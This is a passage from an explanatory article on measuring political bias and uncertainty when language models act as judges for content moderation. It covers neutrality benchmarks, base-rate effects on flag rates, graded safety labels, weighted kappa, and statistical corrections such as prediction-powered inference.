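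The model refused at least one request for support on 94 of the claims, but refused to write a refutation for only 2. For example, it would not support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Changing the instructions also changed roughly half of the retrieved documents. Yet no verdict's share of the claims changed by more than 4 percentage points, so the last step seems to have corrected for much of the difference.

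Most AVeriTeC claims are false, and refusing to argue for a falsehood isn't political skew. Bakke and Heggelund also did not sort the claims by party. The refusals would show political skew if the model declined to support one side's true claims more often than the other's. A developer could test this by counting refusals for each side on true claims only.

A judge with web search can also draw its evidence mainly from one side. In the PolitiFact experiment, DeVerna and colleagues found that the search-enabled GPT models tended to cite left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings, even when PolitiFact, their most frequent source, was excluded. The political scores describe a site's audience rather than its content, and range from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter to +1 for one that only Republicans shared. PolitiFact's score is −0.3.

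DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the models and their search tools favour sites with left-leaning audiences, or reliable sites tend to have such audiences. To find out, a researcher could list every site that covered a given claim and compare those with equal reliability ratings. If the models repeatedly left out those with conservative audiences, the selection would be skewed.

### Models as judges of neutrality

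Developers also use automated judges to measure whether chatbots are politically neutral. If the judge leans one way, a chatbot that leans the same way can appear balanced.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six chatbots on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. The two requests in each pair came from opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. They don't show which side received the better answers from Llama 4 or any other chatbot.

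Claude graded its own answers as well as its competitors', and a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Claude ranked two competitors above itself, which is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic also repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The automated graders agreed with one another more often than human raters did in a similar exercise. The chatbots' overall even-handedness scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86, but with only six chatbots, a single outlier such as Llama 4 can strongly affect a correlation.

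In a sample of 250 prompts, the graders also differed most on Llama 4, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when both were helpful but one was clearer and more persuasive, whereas Claude rejected such pairs. The graders had the same instructions but apparently gave different weight to the quality of the arguments. A developer who used only GPT-5 as the grader would probably have seen a smaller problem with Llama 4.

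The chatbots' settings may also have affected the results. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Changing the grader can't correct for that difference.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five forms of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. Among older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the worst scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. Part of a chatbot's score may therefore come from the grader's strictness,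 so it needs to be compared with the reference answers' score.

Charged liberal questions increased the bias scores more than charged conservative ones did. This could be unequal treatment, but the questions are only loosely matched. In one set, the liberal version mentions children dying while seeking asylum and the conservative version describes an invasion, and the two may not be equally provocative.

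OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes conversations about recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses were about politics, almost 1% of those could still show signs of bias.

Judges from different companies can agree closely and still misplace the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used judges from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to score chatbots' behaviour in political role-play, from −100 for fully right-wing to +100 for fully left-wing. Agreement between the judges (kappa) was between 0.84 and 0.91. As a check, the judges also scored three prepared responses. The left-leaning one averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. The judges gave the balanced response nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

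The scale may be partly responsible. It combines ratings for ten traits, five liberal and five conservative, including "moral certainty" and "nuanced pragmatism". Judging from how the traits are paired, certainty probably counts as conservative and nuance as liberal. If so, a balanced response would score left of centre even with a neutral judge. One balanced response is also not enough to locate the centre precisely.

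The results look different depending on where zero is set. On the original scale, Llama averaged +38.6, Claude +24.8 and Grok −7.8. If the judges' scores are off by the same amount everywhere on the scale, measuring from the balanced response instead would give +23.1, +9.3 and −23.3. That would put Claude fairly close to the centre and Grok about as far to the right as Llama is to the left. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge a conflict of interest in using Claude as both judge and subject. They average the three judges' scores to reduce its influence, but averaging can't remove an error that all three share.

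Human raters avoid this circularity. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the political slant of answers from 24 models. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Many Democrats saw this too, so Republican distrust of technology companies can't be the whole explanation. Raters have their own political leanings, but researchers can record them and report each party's ratings separately. The study measured how readers perceive answers, though, and a model whose answers seem left-leaning may still label posts fairly.

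### Unequal flagging without bias

Suppose a judge flags 20% of posts from Party A and 12.5% of posts from Party B. Supporters of Party A may conclude that the judge is biased, but the gap could also arise because their side posts more falsehoods. If q is the share of a party's posts that are actually harmful under the policy, then

flag rate = q × recall + (1 − q) × false positive rate

The example below assumes 1,000 posts from each party. Of these, 200 from Party A and 100 from Party B break a rule against false claims. Both judges flag 80% of the false posts from each side.

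| | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Posts flagged, A | Posts flagged, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 5% | 5% | 200 | 125 |
| Second judge | 5% | 13.3% | 200 | 200 |

The first judge has the same error rates for both parties but flags their posts at different rates. The second flags both parties' posts at the same rate, but only because it wrongly flags acceptable posts from Party B far more often. A developer who aimed for equal flag rates would choose the second judge, even though it is skewed against Party B.

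Even the first judge could seem unfair to Party B. Of its 125 flags on Party B's posts, 45 are wrong (36%), compared with 40 of its 200 flags on Party A's posts (20%). Supporters of Party B would see a larger share of the flags on their side's posts overturned on appeal. When the two sides have different shares of false posts, an imperfect judge with equal recall and equal false positive rates will always have a higher share of wrong flags for the side with the smaller share of false posts. The developer has to decide whether it matters more to equalize recall and false positive rates or the share of flags that are wrong.

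This base-rate problem occurs on real platforms. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter was substantially more likely to suspend the pro-Trump or conservative users. But these users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, so even a neutral policy against misinformation could have led to more suspensions among them. The paper found a similar link between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets, which included people from 16 countries.

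Mosleh and colleagues compared several sets of ratings to address the objection that left-leaning experts had decided which sites were low-quality. In a column for Bloomberg, Flam describes three groups of raters: professional fact-checkers, a politically mixed group of laypeople and a group of only Republicans. The difference in sharing remained whichever group supplied the ratings, which is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on liberal definitions of quality. However, the ratings apply to whole sites, so a true story from an unreliable site counts as low-quality and a false one from a reputable site doesn't.

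Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead. They used Community Notes, which require agreement between people who usually disagree. Of the posts flagged as misleading, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats, and the researchers found no meaningful surplus of Republicans among X's users that could explain the difference. The comparison still depends on which posts volunteers choose to examine. Chuai and colleagues found that X withdraws notes more often from posts by left-leaning authors, which could explain a small part of the gap.

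MIT Sloan's press release about the Twitter study says that unequal sanctions are not evidence of biased policies, but it would be safer to say that they can't settle whether the policies are biased. Conservatives may share more misinformation and also face a stricter standard for the same content. The study shows that unequal suspensions can arise without bias, but it doesn't measure how often Twitter suspended people wrongly.

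### Separating skew from base rates

To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs reference labels that neither party controls. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could apply the written policy to a random sample of real posts, without seeing who wrote them or how the judge labeled them. The sample has to include posts the judge did not flag, because any harmful posts it missed are among them. The developer can then calculate recall and the false positive rate separately for each side. If one side's posts break the policy more often and the judge has no skew, the flag rates will differ between the sides, but recall and the false positive rate will be similar.

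Such a comparison needs a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%, the developer needs about 430 acceptable posts from each side. (A later section explains how to correct harm rates separately for each side.)

If the error rates differ, matched pairs can help find the cause. A judge that changes its label when only the party changes is responding to the party. If its labels stay the same, the cause may be something more common in one side's posts, such as vulgar language or unfamiliar slang. The developer can test this by having someone rewrite the wrongly flagged posts in plain language without changing their claims. If the flags disappear, the judge was probably reacting to style. If they remain, the judge may be making factual errors on subjects that one side discusses more.

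Some posts will divide the panel along party lines even with a written policy. These posts have no agreed answer to count errors against, and a majority vote in an evenly split panel could depend on one person. The developer can instead report how often the judge matches each party's majority. A judge that matched Democrats on 80% of these posts and Republicans on 20% would favour the Democratic view of the disputed cases. Its judgments could still be correct if the evidence supports the Democrats on those claims, so the developer should have someone check the factual claims before trying to move the judge towards 50%.

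## Do graded labels work better than two?

Some posts divide even a politically balanced panel applying a written policy, but if there are only two labels, each post must still get one or the other. Graded labels add one or more levels in between, such as "controversial". A middle level lets a developer decide later how strict to be, which can raise a judge's scores considerably. It helps little if the developer always treats the middle level the same way, and it often leaves unclear why an item was placed there.

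### Four meanings of a middle level

A middle label can mean that the content is moderately severe, that human raters split, that the judge is unsure, or that the answer depends on the policy. The claim "Noncitizens are voting in our elections" is literally true, since audits in several US states have found small numbers of cases, but it suggests a much larger number. A judge could put the probability that this claim is unsafe at 97% even if only half of human raters call it unsafe.

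| Meaning of the middle level | Does this claim belong there? | What to do with such items |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate severity | Yes: it may lower trust in elections but stops nobody from voting | Add context instead of removing them |
| Raters split | Yes: half call it unsafe | Decide whose judgment counts |
| Judge unsure | No: the judge is almost certain | Find evidence or ask a person |
| Policy-dependent | Yes: policies differ on claims that are true but misleading | Write a clearer rule |

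If "controversial" covers all four, the developer can't tell which response is right. Sending this claim to human reviewers wouldn't help much, because they would probably split as the raters did. But if "controversial" covers only the judge's own doubt, the claim is labeled simply "unsafe", and the developer never learns that half of raters disagree.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* mixes two of these meanings. It defines controversial content as "context-dependent or subject to disagreement across different applications", which is policy-dependence, but lists it as the middle of three severity levels. Severity and policy-dependence don't always go together. Nearly every policy permits a mildly rude remark about a senator, while policies differ on graphic footage of a political assassination, which is far more disturbing.

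### How Qwen3Guard builds its middle level

The Qwen Team had few controversial examples, either from human annotators or from the models that generated training data. It therefore created the label in four steps:

1. The team splits its training data into two halves, A and B.
2. It trains two models on half A, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model is strict and the other loose.
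3. Both models label half B. If one says "safe" and the other "unsafe", the item becomes "controversial".
4. The team then swaps the halves, so that models trained on B label A.

Each model labels only examples it has not trained on, which keeps it from repeating labels it has memorised. The team then uses a larger model to clean up the labels.

The number of texts labelled controversial depends partly on the mix of safe and unsafe training examples the developer chose. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of each gives a text a 60% probability of being unsafe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In an idealised case, doubling the safe examples halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or 43%, and the text is labelled "safe". Doubling the unsafe examples instead raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and the text stays "unsafe". With these two mixes, every text that the balanced model places between 33% and 67% would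 get conflicting labels and become controversial. More uneven mixes would widen that band.

The Qwen Team contradicts itself on which mix of safe and unsafe examples makes a model strict. It first reports that doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive, as expected. It then describes the model with extra safe examples as strict and the one with extra unsafe examples as loose, which is probably backwards. The final labels are the same either way, because any conflict between the two models counts as controversial, but anyone reproducing the method would need to know which description is correct.

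A conflict between the two models shows that a text is close to their boundary, but not that people disagree about it politically. Both models learn from the same kind of labels, many of which come from votes by other Qwen models, and the method never compares the answers of people with different politics. If the training labels consistently treated claims about noncitizen voting as unsafe, both models would probably label the example above unsafe, even though half of raters disagreed. An oddly worded request that isn't politically contested could still get the middle label.

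### What the third label adds

To score Qwen3Guard on tests with only two labels, the team had to count "controversial" as either unsafe or safe. The choice makes a large difference to the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on prompts:

| Test | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen Team's Chinese political set | 88.6 | 72.3 |

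The model's labels are the same in both columns. The Qwen Team attributes the results in the first two rows to the tests' policies, since OpenAI's set is fairly permissive and Aegis is strict. A developer who saw only one column could easily conclude that the model was poor at one of these tests, when it had mostly used a different threshold for harm.

The political result is more worrying. The set has 1,412 prompts, and the team considers 862 of them harmful, so a judge that labelled every prompt harmful would score an F1 of 75.8. Qwen3Guard scores lower than that when controversial prompts are counted as safe, so it must have put many of the prompts its own developer considers harmful in the middle level.

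The two settings usually differ less when the model judges chatbots' answers than when it judges users' prompts. On answers in the political set, for example, the scores are 90.4 and 85.3. The team suggests that some test makers allow borderline prompts because they expect the chatbot to respond safely, while others want to block such prompts before they reach the chatbot.

The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label, which allows a direct comparison. These are averages of its published scores on seven English prompt tests:

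| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Two labels | 85.8 |
| Three labels, controversial always unsafe | 85.6 |
| Three labels, controversial always safe | 85.1 |
| Three labels, better setting for each test | 89.4 |

So the third label improves the average only when someone picks the right setting for each test. This is still useful, because a developer knows which policy applies and can choose the setting with a few hundred labelled examples, without retraining the model.

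Choosing the better setting for each test makes Qwen3Guard look too good in comparisons with other guard models. The team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model on this basis, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, which has only one setting. With either setting fixed across all tests, Qwen3Guard averages about 86.

*FlexGuard* (2026) extends the idea by having a guard model give each text a risk score from 0 to 100, so developers can set a different cut-off for each deployment. In its tests, existing guard models did substantially worse when the required strictness changed, even when the testers tuned a cut-off for each level. A finer score gives developers more possible cut-offs, but it can mix the four meanings just as a middle level can.

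The middle level also disappears once a system has to act. When the Qwen Team used its guard model to train a chatbot for safety alone, the reward treated "controversial" the same as "unsafe", so a chatbot trained that way would learn to avoid disputed political answers as strongly as dangerous ones.

### Five levels from three judges

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, built a five-level scale from disagreements between judges. Their dataset covers images, users' requests about them and chatbots' responses. For requests and responses, they combined the verdicts of Qwen3Guard, which has three labels, with those of Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL, which have two each. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations. The researchers checked how often each combination occurred on items that two existing datasets labelled unsafe, then grouped combinations with similar rates:

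| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The researchers present the steady rise as support for the order of the levels, but they used the same data to form the groups, which itself produces much of the rise. The table is more useful for showing what the labels mean. For example, "Boundary uncertain" means that, given the three judges' verdicts, the answer is close to 50-50.

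These levels therefore describe uncertainty, yet Wang and colleagues also convert them into a 0-to-100 score for severity of risk. A mild insult that all three judges flag would be "unsafe core", while a serious threat in coded language that only one or two flag would fall in the middle. Some of the disagreement also arises because Qwen3Guard processes only the text, not the image.

Comparisons with human judgments support the broad order of graded labels but not the fine distinctions. Five annotators assigned levels to 600 items. The original labels matched their most common answer on 52.5% of the items and were within one level of it on 83.8%. In a separate test, annotators compared pairs of items and could call a pair equal. When the trained guard model's scores differed by at least 50 points, annotators agreed about which item was riskier 96.6% of the time. When the scores differed by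 less than 5 points, they agreed only 34.4% of the time, so a difference such as 62 versus 65 doesn't give developers a reliable ranking.

The strongest evidence for graded labels here concerns training. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training their guard model and tested each version on 11 tasks with two-way labels. Replacing two-way training labels with five levels brought the largest improvement. Graded labels may therefore be worth collecting even if the final decision is binary, because they show the model which examples are clear and which are doubtful. (The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each test, which may account for part of the gain, as it did for Qwen3Guard.)

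### The cost of extra levels

Exact agreement tends to fall as a scale gets longer. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score chatbots' answers to harmful requests in four Indian languages, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance. Native speakers scored 100 answers in each language on the same scale. The researchers then merged scores of 3 and above into "unsafe" and recalculated Cohen's kappa between the judge and the people:

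| Language | Five levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Marathi | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Bengali | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Punjabi | 0.84 | 1.00 |

(The paper's text gives 0.84 instead of 0.89 for Bengali on two levels.)

Merging levels cannot lower percent agreement, because two raters who both chose 4 would also both choose "unsafe". Kappa could fall, since merging also changes chance agreement, but here it rose in every language. The two-way label is therefore easier to reproduce, but it doesn't distinguish a partial answer from full compliance.

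Mondal and colleagues counted scores of 3 and above as harmful when they checked the judge, but only 4s and 5s as successful attacks in their main results. In Punjabi, the choice of cut-off changes which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looks safer under the higher cut-off, because 65% of its answers scored 4 or 5, compared with 73% of Qwen3-8B's. But another 25% of Llama's answers scored 3, compared with 9% of Qwen's, so the lower cut-off gives Llama a harm rate of 90% and Qwen 83%. Readers could not have seen this reversal if the benchmark had stored only two-way labels.

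Judges can also use the middle level differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six models to label 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The share labelled dual-use ranged from 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for Gemma 3. Gemma and Gemini labelled nearly the same share unsafe, 28% and 29%, but Gemini labelled only 25% dual-use. A developer who blocked everything not labelled safe would block 87% of these requests with Gemma and 55% with Gemini. Professional fact-checkers also disagree most about partly true claims. The five models in the Lenz study rarely all agreed except on True and False.

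A graded scale can also hide political skew. A judge might call one party's angry posts "controversial" and the other's equally angry posts "unsafe". A matched-pair test that merged the two levels would find no difference, although a platform might add a note to one post and remove the other. Developers who treat the levels differently should compare matched posts at each level.

### Giving credit for near misses

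Unlike ordinary kappa, weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its distance:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij × o_ij) / (Σ w_ij × e_ij)

Here o_ij is the share of items that one rater puts at level i and the other at level j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty. The common quadratic version sets w_ij = (i − j)² / (K − 1)² for a scale with K levels. On a three-level scale, the penalty is 0 for exact agreement, 0.25 for a difference of one level and 1 for a difference of two.

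Suppose two raters label 100 claims, and each calls 50 safe, 30 controversial and 20 unsafe. They give the same label to 60 claims. By chance they would agree on 38%, so ordinary kappa is (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 0.35. They would also be one level apart on 42% of claims by chance and two levels apart on 20%. If the penalty is 0.25 for one level and 1 for two, the expected penalty is 0.42 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.305.

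| | All 40 disagreements are one level apart | All 40 are safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Observed penalty | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.67 | −0.31 |

Only weighted kappa separates the two pairs of raters, and the second pair does worse than chance.

Weighted kappa can also make agreement look too high, especially on long scales. The original SafeAtlas-VL labels had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.73 with human labels, even though barely half of them matched exactly. On five levels, a one-level miss receives only 1/16 of the maximum penalty, so 0.73 isn't comparable with a kappa from a three-level scale. The formula also gives every one-level miss the same penalty, including one that crosses the line between leaving a post up and removing it. A developer should therefore report error rates at that line alongside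 weighted kappa.

### Separate answers instead of one scale

Another option is to ask the judge separately whether a claim is true, how severe its harm is and whether it breaks a rule. If the policy prohibits only false statements, the answers for the noncitizen-voting claim could be "literally true but misleading", "moderate harm" and "no breach". A developer who later changed the rule could keep the first two answers and redo only the third.

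Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested something similar by asking judges six yes/no questions about each chatbot response, including whether it was safe, gave warnings and explained its decision. They measured each judge's consistency across six languages using Krippendorff's alpha. For regulated advice and automated decisions, alpha was between 0.63 and 0.97 on whether the response explained its decision, but at most 0.58 on whether it was safe. (One judge called every response safe, so its alpha could not be calculated.) Part of the gap arises because nearly all the safety verdicts were the same, which lowers alpha. Still, the result suggests that judges are more consistent when they can find the answer to a question in the text.

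Splitting a vague question into smaller vague questions doesn't help much. Verdicts on cultural sensitivity were mostly inconsistent. Of the five judges with an alpha for that question, four scored 0.36 or less. None of the six questions was about truth, so the experiment doesn't show how well separate scores would work for political claims. Each score also needs its own reference labels and a rule for combining it with the others. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, applying such a rule produced more violations than direct judgments did.

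### "Not enough information"

A judge may lack the evidence for any verdict, as with a rumour that a polling place has just closed early. It therefore needs a "cannot tell" option outside the scale, because putting that option between "safe" and "unsafe" would treat missing evidence as moderate harm.

DeVerna and colleagues also analysed how models used the "not enough information" option in the PolitiFact experiment. When a model received summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the researchers counted an abstention as correct if the summary for the claim was missing and wrong if it was included. The models typically abstained on fewer than 10% of claims, and their abstentions had low precision and recall. They often gave a rating when the right summary was missing and abstained when it was available.

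The test was hard to do well on. The right summary was provided for 97% of claims, so a model that never abstained would have been correct 97% of the time. If a model abstained on 80 of 1,000 claims, its precision would be at most 37.5%, because only 30 claims lacked their summary. Some abstentions or ratings that counted as wrong may also have been reasonable, because a model could already know the answer or find it in the summary of a similar claim.

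Abstentions were nearly twice as common for claims that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire. The search for summaries failed more often on these claims, so abstaining may have been a sensible response to missing evidence. But if a platform's moderation system leaves a post up whenever the model abstains, the most absurd fabrications could be among the posts most likely to stay up, because little has been written about them.

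### How many levels to use

Two levels are enough when the policy settles the question and leads to a single action. Several levels make sense when they lead to different actions, such as leaving a post up, adding context to it, or removing it, or when one judge serves products with different policies. Each level then needs a written definition that uses only one of the four meanings. If the developer can't say how a "controversial" post would be handled differently, the extra level will mainly add disagreement.

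A "cannot tell" option is useful only if it leads to a further step, such as a search for evidence, a human review or a second check the following day. Developers should report how often the judge uses it, because a judge can raise its accuracy by abstaining on every difficult claim. They should count abstentions separately for each political side. A judge that is equally accurate on both parties' posts when it gives a verdict could still abstain much more often on one party's falsehoods, and so leave more of them up.

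## How should uncertainty in harm judgments be reported?

Developers usually report a judge's labels as a single harm rate, sometimes with a confidence interval. If a judge flags 1,300 of 10,000 posts, the standard 95% interval is

0.13 ± 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 10,000)

or about 12.3% to 13.7%. That looks precise, but it only describes how much the flagged share would vary if the developer drew another 10,000 posts and ran the same judge with the same prompt. The true harm rate could still be 10% or 20%.

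### Four sources of uncertainty

| Source | In the standard interval? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Few items | Yes | Calculate it from the sample size |
| Judge error | No | Have people label a random sample |
| Choice of judge or prompt | No | Repeat the test with other judges and prompts |
| Disputed reference labels | No | Recompute the result with each rater group's labels |

Collecting more posts reduces only the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. If the judge makes systematic errors, a larger sample gives a narrower interval around the same wrong figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30% on the two kinds of item. With 1,000 items per test, the standard 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled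 out.

Rerunning the same prompt reveals little about how much the prompt affects the results. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, tested open models on seven safety benchmarks. Changing the random seed moved their error rates by about one percentage point at most. Hu also changed the prompt for four models on three benchmarks. In four of the 12 combinations, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed whether the model mainly flagged too much or too little. Rewording the policy did so in only one.

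### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people have labelled some of the posts, a developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the harm rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The flagged rate is the share of all posts that the judge labels unsafe. Sensitivity, which earlier sections called recall, is the share of harmful posts that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable posts that it does not flag, or 1 minus the false positive rate. The formula rearranges the earlier equation for a party's flag rate to give the share of posts that are actually harmful. Rogan and Gladen proposed it for medical screening in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language models.

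The correction can go badly wrong if a developer uses the same error rates for both political sides. In this invented example, the two sides' posts are equally harmful, but the judge wrongly flags more acceptable posts from the right:

| | Left-coded posts | Right-coded posts |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Flagged rate | 13.0% | 19.3% |
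| Corrected with each side's own error rates | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected with the pooled specificity, 0.915 | 5.9% | 14.1% |

For right-coded posts, the correct calculation is (0.193 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.073 / 0.73, or 10%. Pooling the specificity produces a false gap of 8.2 percentage points, which is even larger than the raw gap of 6.3 points. When the correction uses the same error rates for both sides, it divides the raw gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so the gap always grows.

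Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. LLM judges marked two chatbots' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the labels with the same error rates for both chatbots put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Using separate error rates removed the false result but widened the interval, which ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's answers, so those labels held little information for any correction to recover.

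Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each group. J is 0 for a judge that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. If J clearly differs between groups, they can't share a correction. Groups with similar values may still need different corrections. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.8 for one side, while sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity 0.9 for the other. J is 0.7 for both, but if 10% of each side's posts are harmful, the judge flags 27% of the first side's posts and 17% of the second's. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

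Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each subgroup's results with its own error rates and then combining them. Their example uses short and long answers, but the method works equally well for political sides. There is evidence that judges' errors can differ by side, so political evaluations should use separate error rates by default.

### How many human labels?

Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, so the interval has to include their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels keep the interval narrower than 10 points. This example is unusually favourable because the estimated true rate is zero and the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero.

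An alternative is prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity. In the basic version, the developer measures how much more often the judge flags posts in the labelled sample than people do, then subtracts that difference from the judge's overall rate. If the judge flags 19.3% of right-coded posts overall, and its rate in the labelled sample is 9.3 points above the human rate, the estimate is that people would flag 10% of right-coded posts.

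A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

Here λ controls how much weight the judge gets. The developer chooses the λ that makes the interval narrowest. For a useless judge, this λ is close to 0, so the result depends almost entirely on the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods and derived their variances in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In the example above, each side has 10,000 posts labelled only by the judge, plus a random sample also labelled by people. The paper's formulas give the following 95% margins for this example, in percentage points.

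| Method | 200 human labels: left | 200 human labels: right | 1,000 human labels: left | 1,000 human labels: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±4.2 | ±1.9 | ±1.9 |
| Correction formula | ±4.2 | ±6.3 | ±2.0 | ±3.0 |
| PPI++ | ±2.9 | ±3.5 | ±1.4 | ±1.6 |

The correction formula does no better here than ignoring the judge. Most posts are acceptable, so a small error in the estimated specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. None of the seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected result to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

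Chen and colleagues also used data from Chatbot Arena, with only about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of chatbots. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the correction formula, and an interval 96 points wide rules out almost nothing. Intervals around the raw rates were narrow, but for some pairs they never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data.

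The correction formula is still useful when the labelled posts are not a random sample of the posts in the report. Suppose a developer labelled left-coded posts during an election week, when 30% were harmful, and now wants the rate for a quieter month when 10% are. The basic form of prediction-powered inference would give 14%. The correction formula would still give 10%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. They may not have, since a judge can easily be worse at recognising a new rumour than a familiar one. (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a short overview of both families of methods and their variants.)

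### When people dispute the reference labels

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that some agreed procedure has settled their disagreements. For contested claims, the developer has to show how much the result depends on that procedure.

Reporting uncertainty in harm judgments requires soft labels, which keep every rater's answer instead of only the winning one. If 40% of raters call each of 100 posts unsafe, the harm rate by majority vote is 0%, but the average share of "unsafe" ratings is 40%, so a table that gives only the first figure hides a large minority. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, recommend publishing individual labels where possible, along with how the developer recruited raters and why it excluded any. They add that even researchers who collect individual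 labels usually test their models against a majority or average label.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on labelling political text, separates disagreement that better task design can resolve from disagreement that follows raters' identities, including their party. A developer should fix confusing instructions before reporting that people disagree, so that the final figures don't include disagreement caused by the instructions.

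Where rater groups still disagree, the developer can calculate the harm rate separately with each group's labels and report the range. If a majority of Democratic raters calls 12% of right-coded posts harmful and a majority of Republican raters calls 8% harmful, the report should give both figures. The developer should also recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity with each group's labels, because the groups may disagree about whether a flag is correct. Collecting more posts won't narrow the range from 8% to 12%, because it comes from disagreement between the groups and is not a confidence interval.

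The choice of raters can even reverse a comparison between groups. In a simulation by Chen and Lee, moderators who matched the US population removed 17.5% of the toxicity that women perceived and 14.9% of the toxicity that men perceived. With moderators who matched Reddit's mostly male ones, the figures were 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. The exact figures are uncertain, as an earlier section explained, but a benchmark that reported results from only one of these pools would mislead readers about whom moderation protects.

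### Choosing whose judgments count

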